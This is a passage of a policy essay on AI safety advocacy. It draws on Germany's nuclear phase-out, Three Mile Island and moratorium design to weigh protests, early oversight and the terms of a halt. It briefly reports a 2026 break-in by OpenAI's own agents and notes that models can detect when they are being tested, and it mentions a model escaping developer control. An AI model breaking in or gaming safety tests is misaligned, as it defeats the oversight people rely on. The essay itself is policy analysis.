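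Protest can still defeat a strong industry. After a few hours of reading about Germany's nuclear phase-out, one researcher who has joined AI protests guesses that protest made it 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as protest. The marches after Fukushima may have added that much or less, but without the older anti-nuclear movement, Angela Merkel might have had no Green party to fear.

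### What if an accident comes first?

Safety advocates may not be able to control how broad the fight over AI becomes. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that a major AI disaster would turn the public against the technology and bring on the heavy regulation that companies fear. The article recommends modest oversight early, for the industry's own sake. Government experts would test advanced models, and a central office would collect accident reports so that legislators could write rules that address what had actually gone wrong.

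One analysis links Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That almost certainly overstates the accident's effect, since American orders had collapsed years before it. But the high cost of modifying existing reactors to meet new rules supports the case for regulating early. If AI companies will have to meet strict rules eventually, they have good reason to want those rules in place before they build their products around weaker ones.

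But light oversight may not prevent the disaster. The AEC had advisers and a licensing system, and it still approved large reactors with barely tested emergency cooling. The industry also needs to believe in the danger before it will accept the burden of oversight. Even after the break-in by its own agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused only part of its work.

### What would make the results less crude?

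Legislators in a hurry use proposals that already exist. In 2011 Germany could agree to a full nuclear phase-out within months partly because it had passed one nine years earlier. AI safety advocates could have a targeted law ready for the next crisis, with a slogan simple enough for people who will never read the law. Purser suggests a stronger federal institute that would be required to test the most advanced models, and protection for employees who report dangers. Either proposal could be put in a slogan about as easily as a halt.

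The conditions for lifting a halt matter as much as its breadth. A halt on training more powerful models until they pass an outside safety test would resemble Sweden's 1977 waste law more than California's, because a company could end it by building a safer model. The halt would work only if a dangerous model couldn't pass the test, and many recent models can detect when someone is testing them.

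Expiry dates suit broad halts. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that New York's pause on data centres of 50 megawatts or more has one. Exemptions can help too. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project that had strong local support. An expiry date is riskier for a targeted safety rule, since companies could wait for the rule to lapse. It would be better to let an agency update the technical details, which go out of date much faster than the reasons for the rule.

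Leicht would avoid a broad movement and rely on small groups that each speak for particular people, such as artists or workers. His example to follow is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Groups like this can win precise rules and are hard for others to take over. But none of them has a special reason to care about an AI model that escapes its developers' control, so someone would still have to persuade the wider public that this danger is real.
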